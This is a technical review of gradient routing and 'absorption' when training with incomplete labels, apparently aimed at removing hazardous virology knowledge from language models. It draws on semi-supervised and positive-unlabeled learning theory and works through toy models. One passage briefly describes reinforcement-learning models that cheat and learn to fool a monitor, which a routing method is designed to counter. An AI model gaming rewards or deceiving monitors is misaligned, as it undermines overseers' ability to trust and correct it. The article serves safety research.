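# How partial labels spread to unlabeled examples when training is confined to part of a neural network

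## Partial labels, localized training and what it means for a label to spread

When a developer lets labeled examples of a concept change only one chosen part of a neural network during training, related unlabeled examples tend to change mostly that same part. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *Gradient Routing*. Absorption matters because labels are nearly always incomplete.

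Suppose a developer wants to train a language model that knows little virology, since the knowledge that helps people make vaccines can also help them make weapons. Someone has labeled only half of the virology texts in the training corpus. If the developer removes the labeled texts before training, the model will still learn virology from the unlabeled ones. Alternatively, the developer can keep all the texts, let the labeled ones change only a small set of parameters, and delete those parameters after training. This second plan is worth the trouble only if the unlabeled virology texts also change mainly those parameters.

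### What happens in training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. The language models in this field are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which is two matrices with a row of "neurons" between them. In the *forward pass*, the network processes a text layer by layer and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The intermediate values are called *activations*. The *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

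The *backward pass* works from the loss back through the layers, computing how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. These rates form the *gradient*. An optimizer then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with more text.

This procedure does not confine knowledge of virology to one part of the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that knowledge in a language model is spread over many parameters that serve many contexts. A developer who tries to remove virology after ordinary training by raising the loss on it can therefore ruin the rest of the model too. This is a major reason to act during training instead.

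*Forget data* are the examples of the target concept, here all virology texts, and *retain data* are all other examples. Both terms refer to a text's actual content, whether or not it has been labeled correctly. *Forget loss* and *retain loss* are the prediction errors on each. Developers have only labels, not the true division, so *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) sorts a training set into three groups: texts that a classifier confidently labels as forget data, those it confidently labels as retain data, and an unlabeled remainder. Forget data in the remainder are the *unlabeled forget data*, and most of the questions about absorption concern them.

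*Data filtering* means leaving the labeled forget data out of training. With complete labels it is very hard to improve on, because a model can't memorize text it wasn't trained on. But labeling nearly all of the forget data can mean discarding a lot of harmless data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its targets at 44% precision, so more than half of what it discards is harmless, and it discards over 8% of the training data. Missing labels don't necessarily make filtering fail. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer uses enough compute for pretraining.

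The alternative is *localized training*, in which an example's label determines which parameters training on it may change. The developer sets aside a *designated region*, say a few dozen neurons in each layer, for the target concept. After training, *ablation* deletes the region or sets it to zero.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing is the form of localized training that masks gradients according to each example's label. Cloud and colleagues define it on the network's computational graph, where every node computes a value and passes it along edges to later nodes until the last node gives the loss $L$. Ordinary backpropagation finds the slope at a node $v$ by adding up the contributions from all nodes $u$ that take $v$ as input. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the training example $z_i$:

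$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{child}(v)} \alpha^i_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

The tilde marks a routed derivative, and the recursion starts from the value 1 at the loss. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is standard backpropagation. For a given example, an $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient along that edge, a value between 0 and 1 shrinks it, and a negative value reverses its sign. The forward pass is unchanged.

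In code the rule comes down to one line per layer:

$$x = \text{mask}\cdot \text{act} + (1-\text{mask})\cdot \text{detach}(\text{act})$$

Here *act* is the layer's output, and *detach* returns the same number but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. The two terms add up to *act*, so the prediction doesn't change. The slope of $x$ with respect to *act* is *mask*, because the detached term contributes nothing. In a layer with 1,000 ordinary neurons and 50 designated ones, the mask for a marked virology text is 0 on the ordinary neurons and 1 on the designated ones. All 1,050 neurons help to predict the next token, but the error signal returns through only the 50 designated ones. The mask is 1 everywhere for a recipe, and also for an unmarked virology text, since the developer can't tell it from a recipe.

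This version masks the gradients of *activations*, but some unwanted updates get past the mask. Write one MLP as $h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$ and $y = W_2 h + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and block the error signal at the ordinary entries of $h$. The weights in $W_1$ that feed those neurons then do not change. But the gradient for $W_2$ depends on the values in $h$ and the error arriving at $y$, neither of which the mask changes, so a marked virology text still updates the weights in $W_2$ that take input from the ordinary neurons. The mask also removes part of the error signal that earlier layers receive through $h$, so they adjust as if the ordinary neurons had no influence on the output.

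Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems by masking the gradients of *parameters*. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, computes the full gradient as usual, then sets the entries for all ordinary parameters to zero just before the optimizer's step. This restricts which parameters can change without altering the error signal during backpropagation.

Masking the activations themselves, in the forward pass, is a harsher intervention, because switching neurons off changes the prediction, the loss and every gradient that follows. Shilov and colleagues do use forward masking, but on the labeled retain data, where it trains the rest of the network to cope without the designated region. Their full scheme looks like this:

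| Training text | Forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget data | Whole network | Designated region only |
| Labeled retain data | Designated region switched off | Everything else |
| Unlabeled data of either kind | Whole network | All |

### Absorption

The last row of the table looks like a hole in the scheme. An unmarked virology text is free to change any parameter, and no rule sends its lessons to the designated region. Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why much of the learning seems to end up there anyway. Their account has three steps:

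1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features take part in the predictions on related examples that nobody routed, and so reduce the error on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the network doesn't learn the same features elsewhere.

Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, argues that the model has no pressure to duplicate dangerous information outside the region because it can always use the region when it needs that information. The first commenter under the post reasonably thought this "seems like the main crux", since the whole case for keeping the marked texts in training depends on it.

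Step 2 requires the region to be active while the network reads unlabeled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each domain its own MLP and runs only one of them per text, so unlabeled virology text goes through the retain MLP while the virology MLP is inactive. Inactive features can't reduce the network's error, and Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in DEMix.

Researchers define *absorption* in slightly different ways. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as updates from similar unlabeled examples concentrating in the specialized module. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect into two and defines absorption more narrowly. It calls the first effect *inoculation*, in which an unlabeled example produces a smaller update to the ordinary parameters because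 the region already predicts it well. It uses *absorption* only when a smaller share of each update goes to the ordinary parameters because the example strengthens features that already exist in the region.

Suppose an unlabeled virology text would normally cause 10 units of change, 5 inside the region and 5 outside it. Under pure inoculation, the total might fall to 2, still evenly split. Under absorption in the strict sense, the total stays at 10, but 9 units go to the region. Both leave 1 unit outside, so deleting the region and measuring the loss isn't enough to tell them apart. The three steps above rely on reduced error, so they seem closer to inoculation. The broad sense of absorption, in which confining labeled examples to a region also draws the learning from related unlabeled examples there, covers both inoculation and strict absorption.

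Whether ablation works is a separate question from how well the evidence supports the explanation. Roland and colleagues say absorption still needs to be investigated directly, and Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for the strict version weak.

### Annotations, behaviors and places

Absorption is easily confused with two more familiar kinds of spreading. An *annotation* spreads when someone trains a classifier on the marked texts and uses it to mark more of the corpus. A *behavior* spreads when training on some cases changes what the model does in others. For example, a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse questions about influenza, and it starts refusing questions about Ebola as well.

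In absorption, the place where learning happens spreads to the unmarked virology texts, but the texts stay unmarked, and the model may answer virology questions perfectly well until ablation. Ward and colleagues rely on this distinction in reinforcement learning, with a monitor that detects some forms of cheating. They use its verdict to select which parameters an episode may change, not to set the reward, so learning to fool the monitor doesn't earn the model more reward.

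The three also require different checks. Researchers can compare annotations with the true labels and observe behavior by running the whole model. To find where learning took place, they must delete the region or record which parameters each text changes. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a network might represent influenza and Ebola texts so similarly that a simple classifier reading its activations could flag both, while still storing the facts about Ebola in parameters that the developer intends to keep.

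### Two ways for labels to be incomplete

A corpus with labels on half of its virology texts can arise in two very different ways. The labeler may have recognized every virology text and labeled half of them at random, or it may have found all the journal articles and missed every laboratory protocol and forum thread.

Statisticians who train classifiers from some marked positives and a mass of unmarked data have a precise way to put this. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) defines the *propensity score*

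$$e(x) = \Pr(s = 1 \mid x,\, y = 1),$$

the probability that an example with attributes $x$ carries a label ($s=1$), given that it truly belongs to the concept ($y=1$). With the coin, $e(x)$ is the same for every virology text, and the labels are "selected completely at random". If $e(x)$ varies with the text, the standard term is, confusingly, "selected at random". Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, consider the varying case much more realistic and offer a quick statistical test for whether a dataset meets the simpler assumption. As for why real labels vary, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that people may label the examples that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

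Missing labels are hard to correct for when $e(x)$ is zero for a kind of text, because no examples of it are marked and so there are none to count. When $e(x) = 0.2$, one protocol in five is still marked, and an analyst who knows the score can count each marked protocol five times to compensate.

This difference has a large effect on absorption. When labels are missing at random, the designated region has trained on marked texts of every type that occurs unmarked, so its features should fit the unmarked texts too. When labels cover only part of the concept, absorption can carry over from journal articles to protocols only as far as the same features help to predict both. Cloud and colleagues relied fairly heavily on this kind of transfer when they routed just 20 tokens, among them "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to localize virology in general. Many experiments hide labels at random because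 that is easy to set up, but this is a milder test than labels that cover only part of the concept. A developer's real labels come from keyword lists and classifiers, which will probably miss some types of text entirely.

### Missing knowledge or a damaged network

A rise in forget loss after ablation is alone only weak evidence that the model has lost the capability, since zeroing random parameters would also raise the loss. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge or internal mechanism for a task from one that merely performs badly at it, and a high forget loss is compatible with both.

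The first check is retain loss. In the virology experiment, ablation raised the loss on ordinary web text more than the loss on virology papers (1.94 against 1.69), so the researchers had to repair the model with a little ordinary training before they could make a meaningful comparison. It also helps to train a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing, then delete those neurons to measure how much harm the deletion does by itself. Even with a careful method, some loss of retained ability may be unavoidable, because biology and virology are *entangled*, meaning that learning or removing one changes the other.

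Ablation can also do subtler damage by making the network underestimate how common a word is. Suppose the ablated network assigns the token "virus" a probability of one in a billion everywhere. Each time the word occurs, the loss is 20.7. If "virus" makes up one token in ten thousand, a model with no knowledge of virology could reduce that loss to 9.2 by always predicting the word at that frequency. More than half of the apparent forgetting would then come from getting the word's overall frequency wrong. Shilov and colleagues correct for this with *output calibration*. After ablation, they train one added constant for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary to minimize the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss. These constants can restore a word's overall frequency but not the ability to predict when it belongs in a sentence, so the forget loss that remains after calibration is better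 evidence of missing knowledge.

Raw losses are also hard to compare, because lowering a loss from 10 to 9 takes far less training than lowering it from 3 to 2. Roland and colleagues convert a loss into a *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that a baseline model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the ablated model predicts virology as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. Shilov and colleagues use *leakage*, which compares amounts of text instead. If a model trained on 100 million unlabeled virology tokens predicts virology as well after ablation as an ordinary model trained on 2 million, its leakage is 0.02. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns fully from every virology text that the filter misses.

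Even a calibrated, converted loss measures only the model's current state. The survey *SoK* (2026) argues that forgetting should also count as shallow if the model relearns with minimal guidance. A *relearning test* fine-tunes the ablated model on some forget data and tracks how quickly the knowledge returns. Roland and colleagues use 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, from each removed domain. The natural comparison is with a model trained on filtered data, because that model will also learn virology with enough training.

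The relearning test can mislead, because a model with badly damaged general abilities also relearns slowly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some models recovered little forgotten knowledge under attack because their general abilities had already collapsed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at nearly equal forget accuracy, since the size of a recovery is hard to interpret when one model starts lower than another. Shilov and colleagues instead matched models on general knowledge. Their ablated model had a slightly higher retain loss than the filtered models, so they reran the relearning test from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, when general knowledge was about equally poor.

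## When labels spread across unlabeled data: theory from semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning trains classifiers on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. It concerns how labels spread rather than absorption, but it has the most developed mathematics for the case where only half of the virology texts are labeled. Its theorems give conditions under which the labeled half determines the labels of the other half.

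These mathematical results all assume some connection between how similar two texts are and whether they belong to the same concept. Without that connection, even a large number of unlabeled texts carries no information about which of them are about virology.

### Label propagation

In *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation*, Zhu and Ghahramani (2002) described a simple way to spread labels. Each text is a point in a graph, and the link between texts $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$ that is larger for more similar texts. Labeled forget texts keep the value 1, and labeled retain texts keep the value 0. Every unlabeled text starts at 0. The algorithm repeatedly replaces each unlabeled text's value with the weighted average of its neighbors' values until the values stop changing.

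Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, characterized the final values $f$. These minimize the energy

$$E(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f(i)-f(j))^2,$$

which is large when strongly linked texts have different values. At the minimum, every unlabeled text $j$ satisfies

$$f(j) = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij} f(i)}{\sum_i w_{ij}}.$$

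Suppose a labeled forget text is linked to an unlabeled text A, A is linked to an unlabeled text B, and B is linked to a labeled retain text. If all three links have weight 1, then $A = (1+B)/2$ and $B = A/2$, so $A = 2/3$ and $B = 1/3$. The algorithm approaches these values gradually. A rises to 1/2 in the first round, B to 1/4 in the second, and A to 5/8 in the third.

If the link between A and B weakens to 0.1, the equations become $A = (1 + 0.1B)/1.1$ and $B = 0.1A/1.1$. Now $A = 11/12$ and $B = 1/12$. Strengthening the link has the opposite effect:

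| Weight of the A–B link | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | 1/12 ≈ 0.08 |
| 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| 10 | 11/21 ≈ 0.52 | 10/21 ≈ 0.48 |

An electrical analogy makes these numbers easy to check. If each link is a resistor with conductance $w_{ij}$, the forget text is held at 1 volt and the retain text is grounded, then each text's value is its voltage. With a middle link of 0.1, the resistances are 1, 10 and 1, so ten twelfths of the voltage drops between A and B. Zhu and colleagues also describe a text's value as the probability that a particle starting there and moving along links at random reaches a labeled forget text before a labeled retain text.

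The weak middle link illustrates the *cluster assumption*, which holds that texts in the same dense group share a label and that the boundary between labels runs through sparse regions. A *bridge* is a text or link that joins two clusters. For example, a review of viral vectors for gene therapy may resemble both virology papers and ordinary medical writing. A strong bridge pulls A and B to about one half, even though A's link to the forget text is unchanged.

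Missing links can produce confident wrong answers rather than uncertain ones. Suppose the labeled virology examples include journal articles but no laboratory protocols. An unlabeled virology protocol has a link of weight 0.1 to a labeled virology article and a link of weight 1 to a labeled, harmless protocol for mixing buffer solutions. Its value is $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09, so it is wrongly classified as harmless.

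The method can work well with very few labels, but only if the graph is good. Zhu and colleagues used it to follow two intertwined spirals from 2 labeled and 184 unlabeled points, where nearest-neighbor classification would fail. On real data, they found that assigning every text with a value above 1/2 to class 1 tends to give severely unbalanced classes, because the graph's weights are often poor estimates of the true structure. They fixed this by rescaling the values to match the expected size of each class, which requires a rough estimate of how much forget data the corpus contains.

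### When unlabeled data helps

A gap between clusters is useful only if someone can detect it. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out how wide it must be for $n$ labeled and $m$ unlabeled points in a $d$-dimensional cube. The typical spacing is $n^{-1/d}$ between labeled points and $m^{-1/d}$ between unlabeled points. Leaving out constants and logarithms, unlabeled data reduce the achievable error if the gap $\gamma$ satisfies

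$$m^{-1/d} < \gamma < n^{-1/d}.$$

Unlabeled data help when the gap is too narrow to detect from the labeled points alone but wide enough to detect with the unlabeled points. With 100 labeled and 10 billion unlabeled points in a unit square, this means gaps between about 0.00001 and 0.1. For gaps in this range and a fairly smooth target, the error shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of labeled points. At $n = 100$, this reduces the error from about 0.1 to 0.05.

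These rates assume that $m$ is much larger than $n^{2d}$. With 100 labels, that means well over 100 million unlabeled points in two dimensions and more than $10^{80}$ in 20 dimensions. Language models represent text in thousands of dimensions, so only the qualitative lesson is useful for them.

Unlabeled data can still help when clusters overlap. The densities of two clusters add up where they overlap, and Singh and colleagues show that enough unlabeled points can reveal the jump in density. Their proof assumes that clusters have sharp edges, though, and it's doubtful that a virology cluster does.

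Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, are more pessimistic. They give the learner perfect knowledge of how the unlabeled data are distributed but assume nothing about how labels relate to that distribution. For simple classifiers on a line and smooth distributions, this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that the same holds much more generally. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, disputed the general belief that the savings are marginal without an assumption about how labels relate to the distribution.

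The cluster assumption can also mislead when it seems to hold. Ben-David and colleagues mix two bell curves of equal width, centered at 0 and 2, each with its own label. The sum has a single peak at 1, where the best boundary lies, so a rule that cuts through sparse regions puts the boundary in the wrong place. With curves of different widths, cutting at the sparsest point raises the error from about 0.17 to 0.21, and in a more contrived example it doubles the error. A developer could realistically face this problem if writing about viruses blends gradually into writing about cell biology, because the boundary that matters for safety may then pass through a dense region.

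### Too few labels in a very large corpus

Adding unlabeled data can make label propagation less informative. *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, 2009) analyzes what happens when the number of labels is fixed and the number of unlabeled points grows without limit. In two or more dimensions, the solution approaches a constant with a narrow spike at each labeled point, so it fits the labels perfectly but does not spread them to the unlabeled points.

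This happens because a narrow spike adds almost no energy. A spike of radius $\varepsilon$ has a slope of about $1/\varepsilon$, and its energy per unit volume scales as the square of the slope, $1/\varepsilon^2$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^d$, so its total energy is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d-2}$, which goes to zero for $d > 2$ as the spike narrows. (Two dimensions need a slightly different spike.) In terms of the random walk, the particle visits so many unlabeled points before reaching a label that its starting point barely affects which label it reaches.

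In one simulation, Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two clusters in a plane and labeled two points in each. Solving the equations directly and cutting at the midpoint between the label values misclassified 45% of points. Stopping the repeated averaging after 1,000 rounds, before it converged, reduced the error to about 17%. The direct solution was nearly flat but still contained faint differences, and a well-chosen cutoff recovered sensible classes from them. With only four labels, however, there may be no good way to choose that cutoff.

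One remedy is to allow only predictions built from a few broad patterns of variation across the graph, the leading eigenvectors of its Laplacian matrix. When the clusters are well separated, these patterns are nearly constant within each cluster. The prediction then can't spike at a single labeled point, so a label can change the prediction there only by changing it across the whole cluster. This method stays well-behaved as unlabeled data accumulate.

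### Expansion and the correction of a teacher's errors

Instead of solving for values on a graph, people who train neural networks often train one classifier, the *teacher*, use its predictions as *pseudolabels* for unlabeled data, and train another classifier, the *student*, on those. The student often makes fewer errors than the teacher, even though the pseudolabels include the teacher's errors. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that this must happen under certain conditions.

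Let $P_i$ be the distribution of examples in class $i$, and let $\mathcal N(V)$ be all neighbors of a set $V$, meaning examples that small changes can connect to something in $V$. The class satisfies *$(a,c)$-expansion* if

$$P_i(\mathcal N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\} \quad\text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a.$$

Every small subset must have a neighborhood at least $c$ times its own size. A clump of protocols that resemble only one another would violate this, because its neighborhood would be hardly larger than the clump itself. The theorem also requires the classes to be separated, meaning that a small change can move at most a fraction $\mu$ of examples into another class.

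Expansion corrects the teacher's errors because repeating them fits the training data worse than correcting them. Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of virology texts, $c$ is 6, and the student repeats the error on half of them, or 5% of virology texts. If the student classifies neighbors alike, it must also mislabel their neighborhood, which contains at least 30% of virology texts. The teacher got only 10% of virology texts wrong, so the student contradicts correct pseudolabels on at least 20%. Getting the original 5% right would contradict only 5% of the pseudolabels.

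The exact guarantee is

$$\text{Err(student)} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err(teacher)} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

provided that $c$ is greater than 3 and the teacher's error is below one third in every class. If $c = 6$, the teacher's error is 10% and the classes are perfectly separated, the student's error is at most 4%. A $\mu$ of 1% raises that to 6.4%.

This guarantee applies to a student that minimizes an objective with an explicit penalty for classifying neighbors differently, which ordinary training lacks. The condition also concerns the whole population of possible examples, not the training set. Training examples usually lie too far apart to be neighbors, so the student has to generalize across the gaps between them. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with an image generator. They searched everything it could produce and found close, correctly classified neighbors for typical misclassified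 images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away.

A teacher can also leave some examples unlabeled, as keyword lists and classifiers that abstain when unsure do. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) calculate that directly adapting Wei and colleagues' theorem to this case would require labels on at least two thirds of the data. Their own theorems have no such minimum. They distinguish *pseudolabel correction*, in which the student beats the teacher on examples the teacher labeled, from *coverage expansion*, in which the student does well on examples the teacher left unlabeled.

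Their test case is a crude teacher for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gives no label. A student that counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but then it learns nothing about other reviews. Lang and colleagues instead trained linear classifiers on representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. These students couldn't fit the teacher's labels exactly.

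For a student that treats all neighbors alike, the bound on labeled examples takes the form

$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with teacher} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate and $c$ now measures how well groups of correctly labeled reviews connect to mislabeled ones. Once $c$ exceeds 2/3, the last term is negative. The student's true error must then be lower than its disagreement with the teacher. The student's errors here are the worst of five training runs:

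| True class of review | Measured $c$ | Teacher's error | Student's error, labeled reviews | Student's error, unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

Both error rates on unlabeled reviews are far below the 50% expected from guessing. Correction occurred only for negative reviews, where the measured expansion was high. This agrees with the theory, but two classes in one dataset are weak evidence.

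The measurement may be more useful than the theorem. Lang and colleagues treated paraphrases as neighbors and generated them with language models, for example by preventing the model from producing either keyword. A developer could similarly test whether small changes that preserve meaning would turn a missed virology protocol into something the labeler recognizes. If no such changes exist, the theorem offers no guarantee for that protocol.

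*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, a 2024 follow-up, traces expansion to "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that the student can learn. A virology article with a detailed protocol in its methods section would be an overlap example. So examples that connect parts of the target concept are valuable, even though examples that connect it to retain data are harmful.

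### Learning from positive examples only

Often a developer has reliable labels only for forget data, and the unlabeled remainder contains both kinds. Statisticians call this *positive-unlabeled learning*. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a guarantee from 2002 for a simple recipe: among all classifiers that flag every labeled positive, choose the one that flags the fewest unlabeled examples. Suppose some classifier in the family is perfect, and the family has VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. With probability $1-\delta$, the error is then at most $\varepsilon$ given roughly

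$$\frac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples of each kind, labeled and unlabeled.

The guarantee requires the labeled positives to be a fair sample of all positives. If they include journal articles but no protocols, a classifier that flags only the articles fits every label and flags fewer texts than a correct one. The recipe will therefore select the articles-only classifier, even with more data of the same kind.

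Labels that are "selected completely at random" are the easy case, because the unlabeled positives then look just like the labeled ones. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how easy. Let $c$ now be the constant propensity score, the share of positives that have labels. Train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a text is *labeled* ($s=1$), which requires no negative examples. Then

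$$\Pr(s=1\mid x) = \Pr(s=1\mid x,\,y=1)\,\Pr(y=1\mid x) = c\,\Pr(y=1\mid x).$$

Dividing the classifier's output by $c$ gives the probability that the text is virology. If half of all virology texts have labels ($c = 0.5$) and the classifier outputs 0.4, the text has an 80% chance of being virology. Ranking texts doesn't require $c$.

Elkan and Noto estimate $c$, the fraction of positives that are labeled, by averaging the classifier's output over held-out labeled examples. They tested this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative simulated points, with a fifth of the positives labeled. Using 20 held-out labeled points, they estimated $c$ as 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2. The estimate relies on the labeled examples being unmistakably positive.

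If the propensity score varies, the classifier learns the product $e(x)\Pr(y=1\mid x)$, whose two factors are hard to separate. A protocol that is certainly virology but had a 5% chance of being labeled scores 0.05, and so does a biology chapter with a 10% chance of being virology and a 50% chance of being labeled if it is. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still describes random selection as a standard assumption. Bekker and Davis (2018) proposed a weaker assumption in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods for biased labels need either estimates of the propensity scores or overly restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose.

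Biased labeling increases the number of labels needed. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, compared several ways of choosing the labeled positives. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a fair sample requires about $d/\varepsilon$ labeled examples, while a sample that under-represents part of the concept requires about $d/(r\varepsilon)$. Here $r$ is the neglected part's frequency in the labeled sample divided by its true frequency among positives. The number of labels needed grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero. If protocols appear at a tenth of their true frequency, the developer needs ten times as many labels.

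The result is much worse if the labeled examples come from a different distribution that shares only the rule for what counts as positive. The total number of examples, labeled and unlabeled, must be at least on the order of $(1+1/(2\gamma))^{k/2}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ is the margin between classes. At $\gamma = 0.5$ and $k = 100$, that is about $10^{15}$. This is the worst case over all distributions with that margin, and real text is surely easier.

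Even random labels leave a difficulty when no classifier in the family is perfect and nobody knows what share $\alpha$ of the corpus is positive. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the best possible guarantee is then an error of

$$\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)}{\min(\alpha,1-\alpha)}$$

times that of the best classifier. If 1% of a corpus is virology, the factor is 99. Suppose the best classifier errs on 0.01% of texts. The guarantee is then 0.99%, hardly better than the 1% error from labeling nothing as virology.

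A developer's labeled texts usually come from the same corpus as the unlabeled ones, and removing them lowers the share of positives in the remainder. If 10% of a corpus is virology and half of that is labeled, only about 5.3% of the remainder is virology. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that a common estimate of a classifier's error is biased in this situation, because the estimate treats the remainder as if it were the whole corpus.

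### What carries over to absorption

These theorems all concern the labels a classifier predicts, not where a network stores what it learns, so they can suggest conditions for absorption but can't prove that it will occur.

Self-training differs substantially from gradient routing because it penalizes a student model for repeating its teacher's error, which conflicts with correct pseudolabels on nearby examples. Gradient routing has no such penalty for storing a fact from an unlabeled virology text in the ordinary parameters.

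Still, the theory suggests some reasonable guesses if "neighbors" are texts that the same features help to predict. Absorption should be weaker for unlabeled forget data that also share many features with retain data, because both parts of the network would probably learn from a bridge such as the gene therapy review. Expansion also suggests that the percentage of forget data that is labeled matters less than whether every kind of forget data has labeled neighbors. For example, labeling a random tenth of all virology texts could work better than labeling every journal article but no protocols.

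The spikes that Nadler and colleagues found may also have a counterpart when training is confined to part of a network. A designated region with enough capacity could memorize a small set of labeled texts without forming features that apply to any others. Loss on the labeled texts would be very low, but the region would be of little use on unlabeled ones.

Label propagation takes the similarity graph as fixed, whereas a network forms its features during training, and routing influences which features it forms. This difference could help or hinder the spread of labels to unlabeled examples. Routing journal articles to the region might produce general virology features that also fit protocols, or narrow features of academic prose that don't.

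## Why a specialized region attracts related learning: a worked model

Models with only two changing quantities can show how a designated region could attract learning from unlabeled texts. The models below illustrate this with made-up numbers and are not fitted to any experiment.

### Two parts that share one prediction

For a single forget fact, such as which receptor a virus binds to, the network's prediction is $f + r$, where $f$ comes from the designated region and $r$ from the rest of the network. The target is 1, and both parts start near 0. Ablation removes $f$, so $r$ is the amount of the fact that survives.

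With the loss $\tfrac12(1-f-r)^2$, gradient descent pushes both parts in proportion to the remaining error, $e = 1-f-r$. Every forget example may change $f$, but only the unlabeled fraction $u$ may change $r$. If the region learns $k$ times as fast as the rest, then

$$\frac{df}{dt} = k\,e, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = u\,e.$$

The same error appears in both equations, so $r$ always grows $u/k$ times as fast as $f$. Learning stops when $f + r = 1$, which gives

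$$r = \frac{u}{k+u}.$$

With equal speeds and half the examples labeled, $r$ ends at 1/3. Data filtering would leave $r = 1$. Routing leaves $r$ lower because the unlabeled examples stop changing it once the error is gone, and the labeled examples help the region remove that error sooner.

A small region does much worse. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues set aside 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. If learning speed is proportional to size, $k$ is about 1/32, and $r$ ends at 0.86 even when only 20% of the forget data is unlabeled. This result is hardly better than filtering and much worse than the leakage they measured.

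A developer can raise the region's speed by enlarging it or amplifying its gradients. Ward and colleagues double the region's gradient on examples that their monitor flags, to make up for the updates that the ordinary parameters no longer receive. In the additive model with $k = 1$ and $u = 0.2$, doubling the gradient on labeled examples helps by lowering $r$ from 0.17 to 0.10, but this is still far from zero.

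### When stronger pathways learn faster

The additive model assumes that a part learns equally fast whether it is weak or strong, which is unrealistic for a network with more than one layer. Cloud and colleagues suggested that absorption may amplify the features that cause it, and Shilov and colleagues describe localization as self-reinforcing. Adding a second layer to the model shows how this could happen.

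In the simplest two-layer pathway, an incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$ contribute their product $ab$ to the prediction. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. When both weights are near zero, changing either one hardly affects the prediction, so learning is slow, but it speeds up as the weights grow.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. If $a = b$, the strength $\sigma = ab$ obeys

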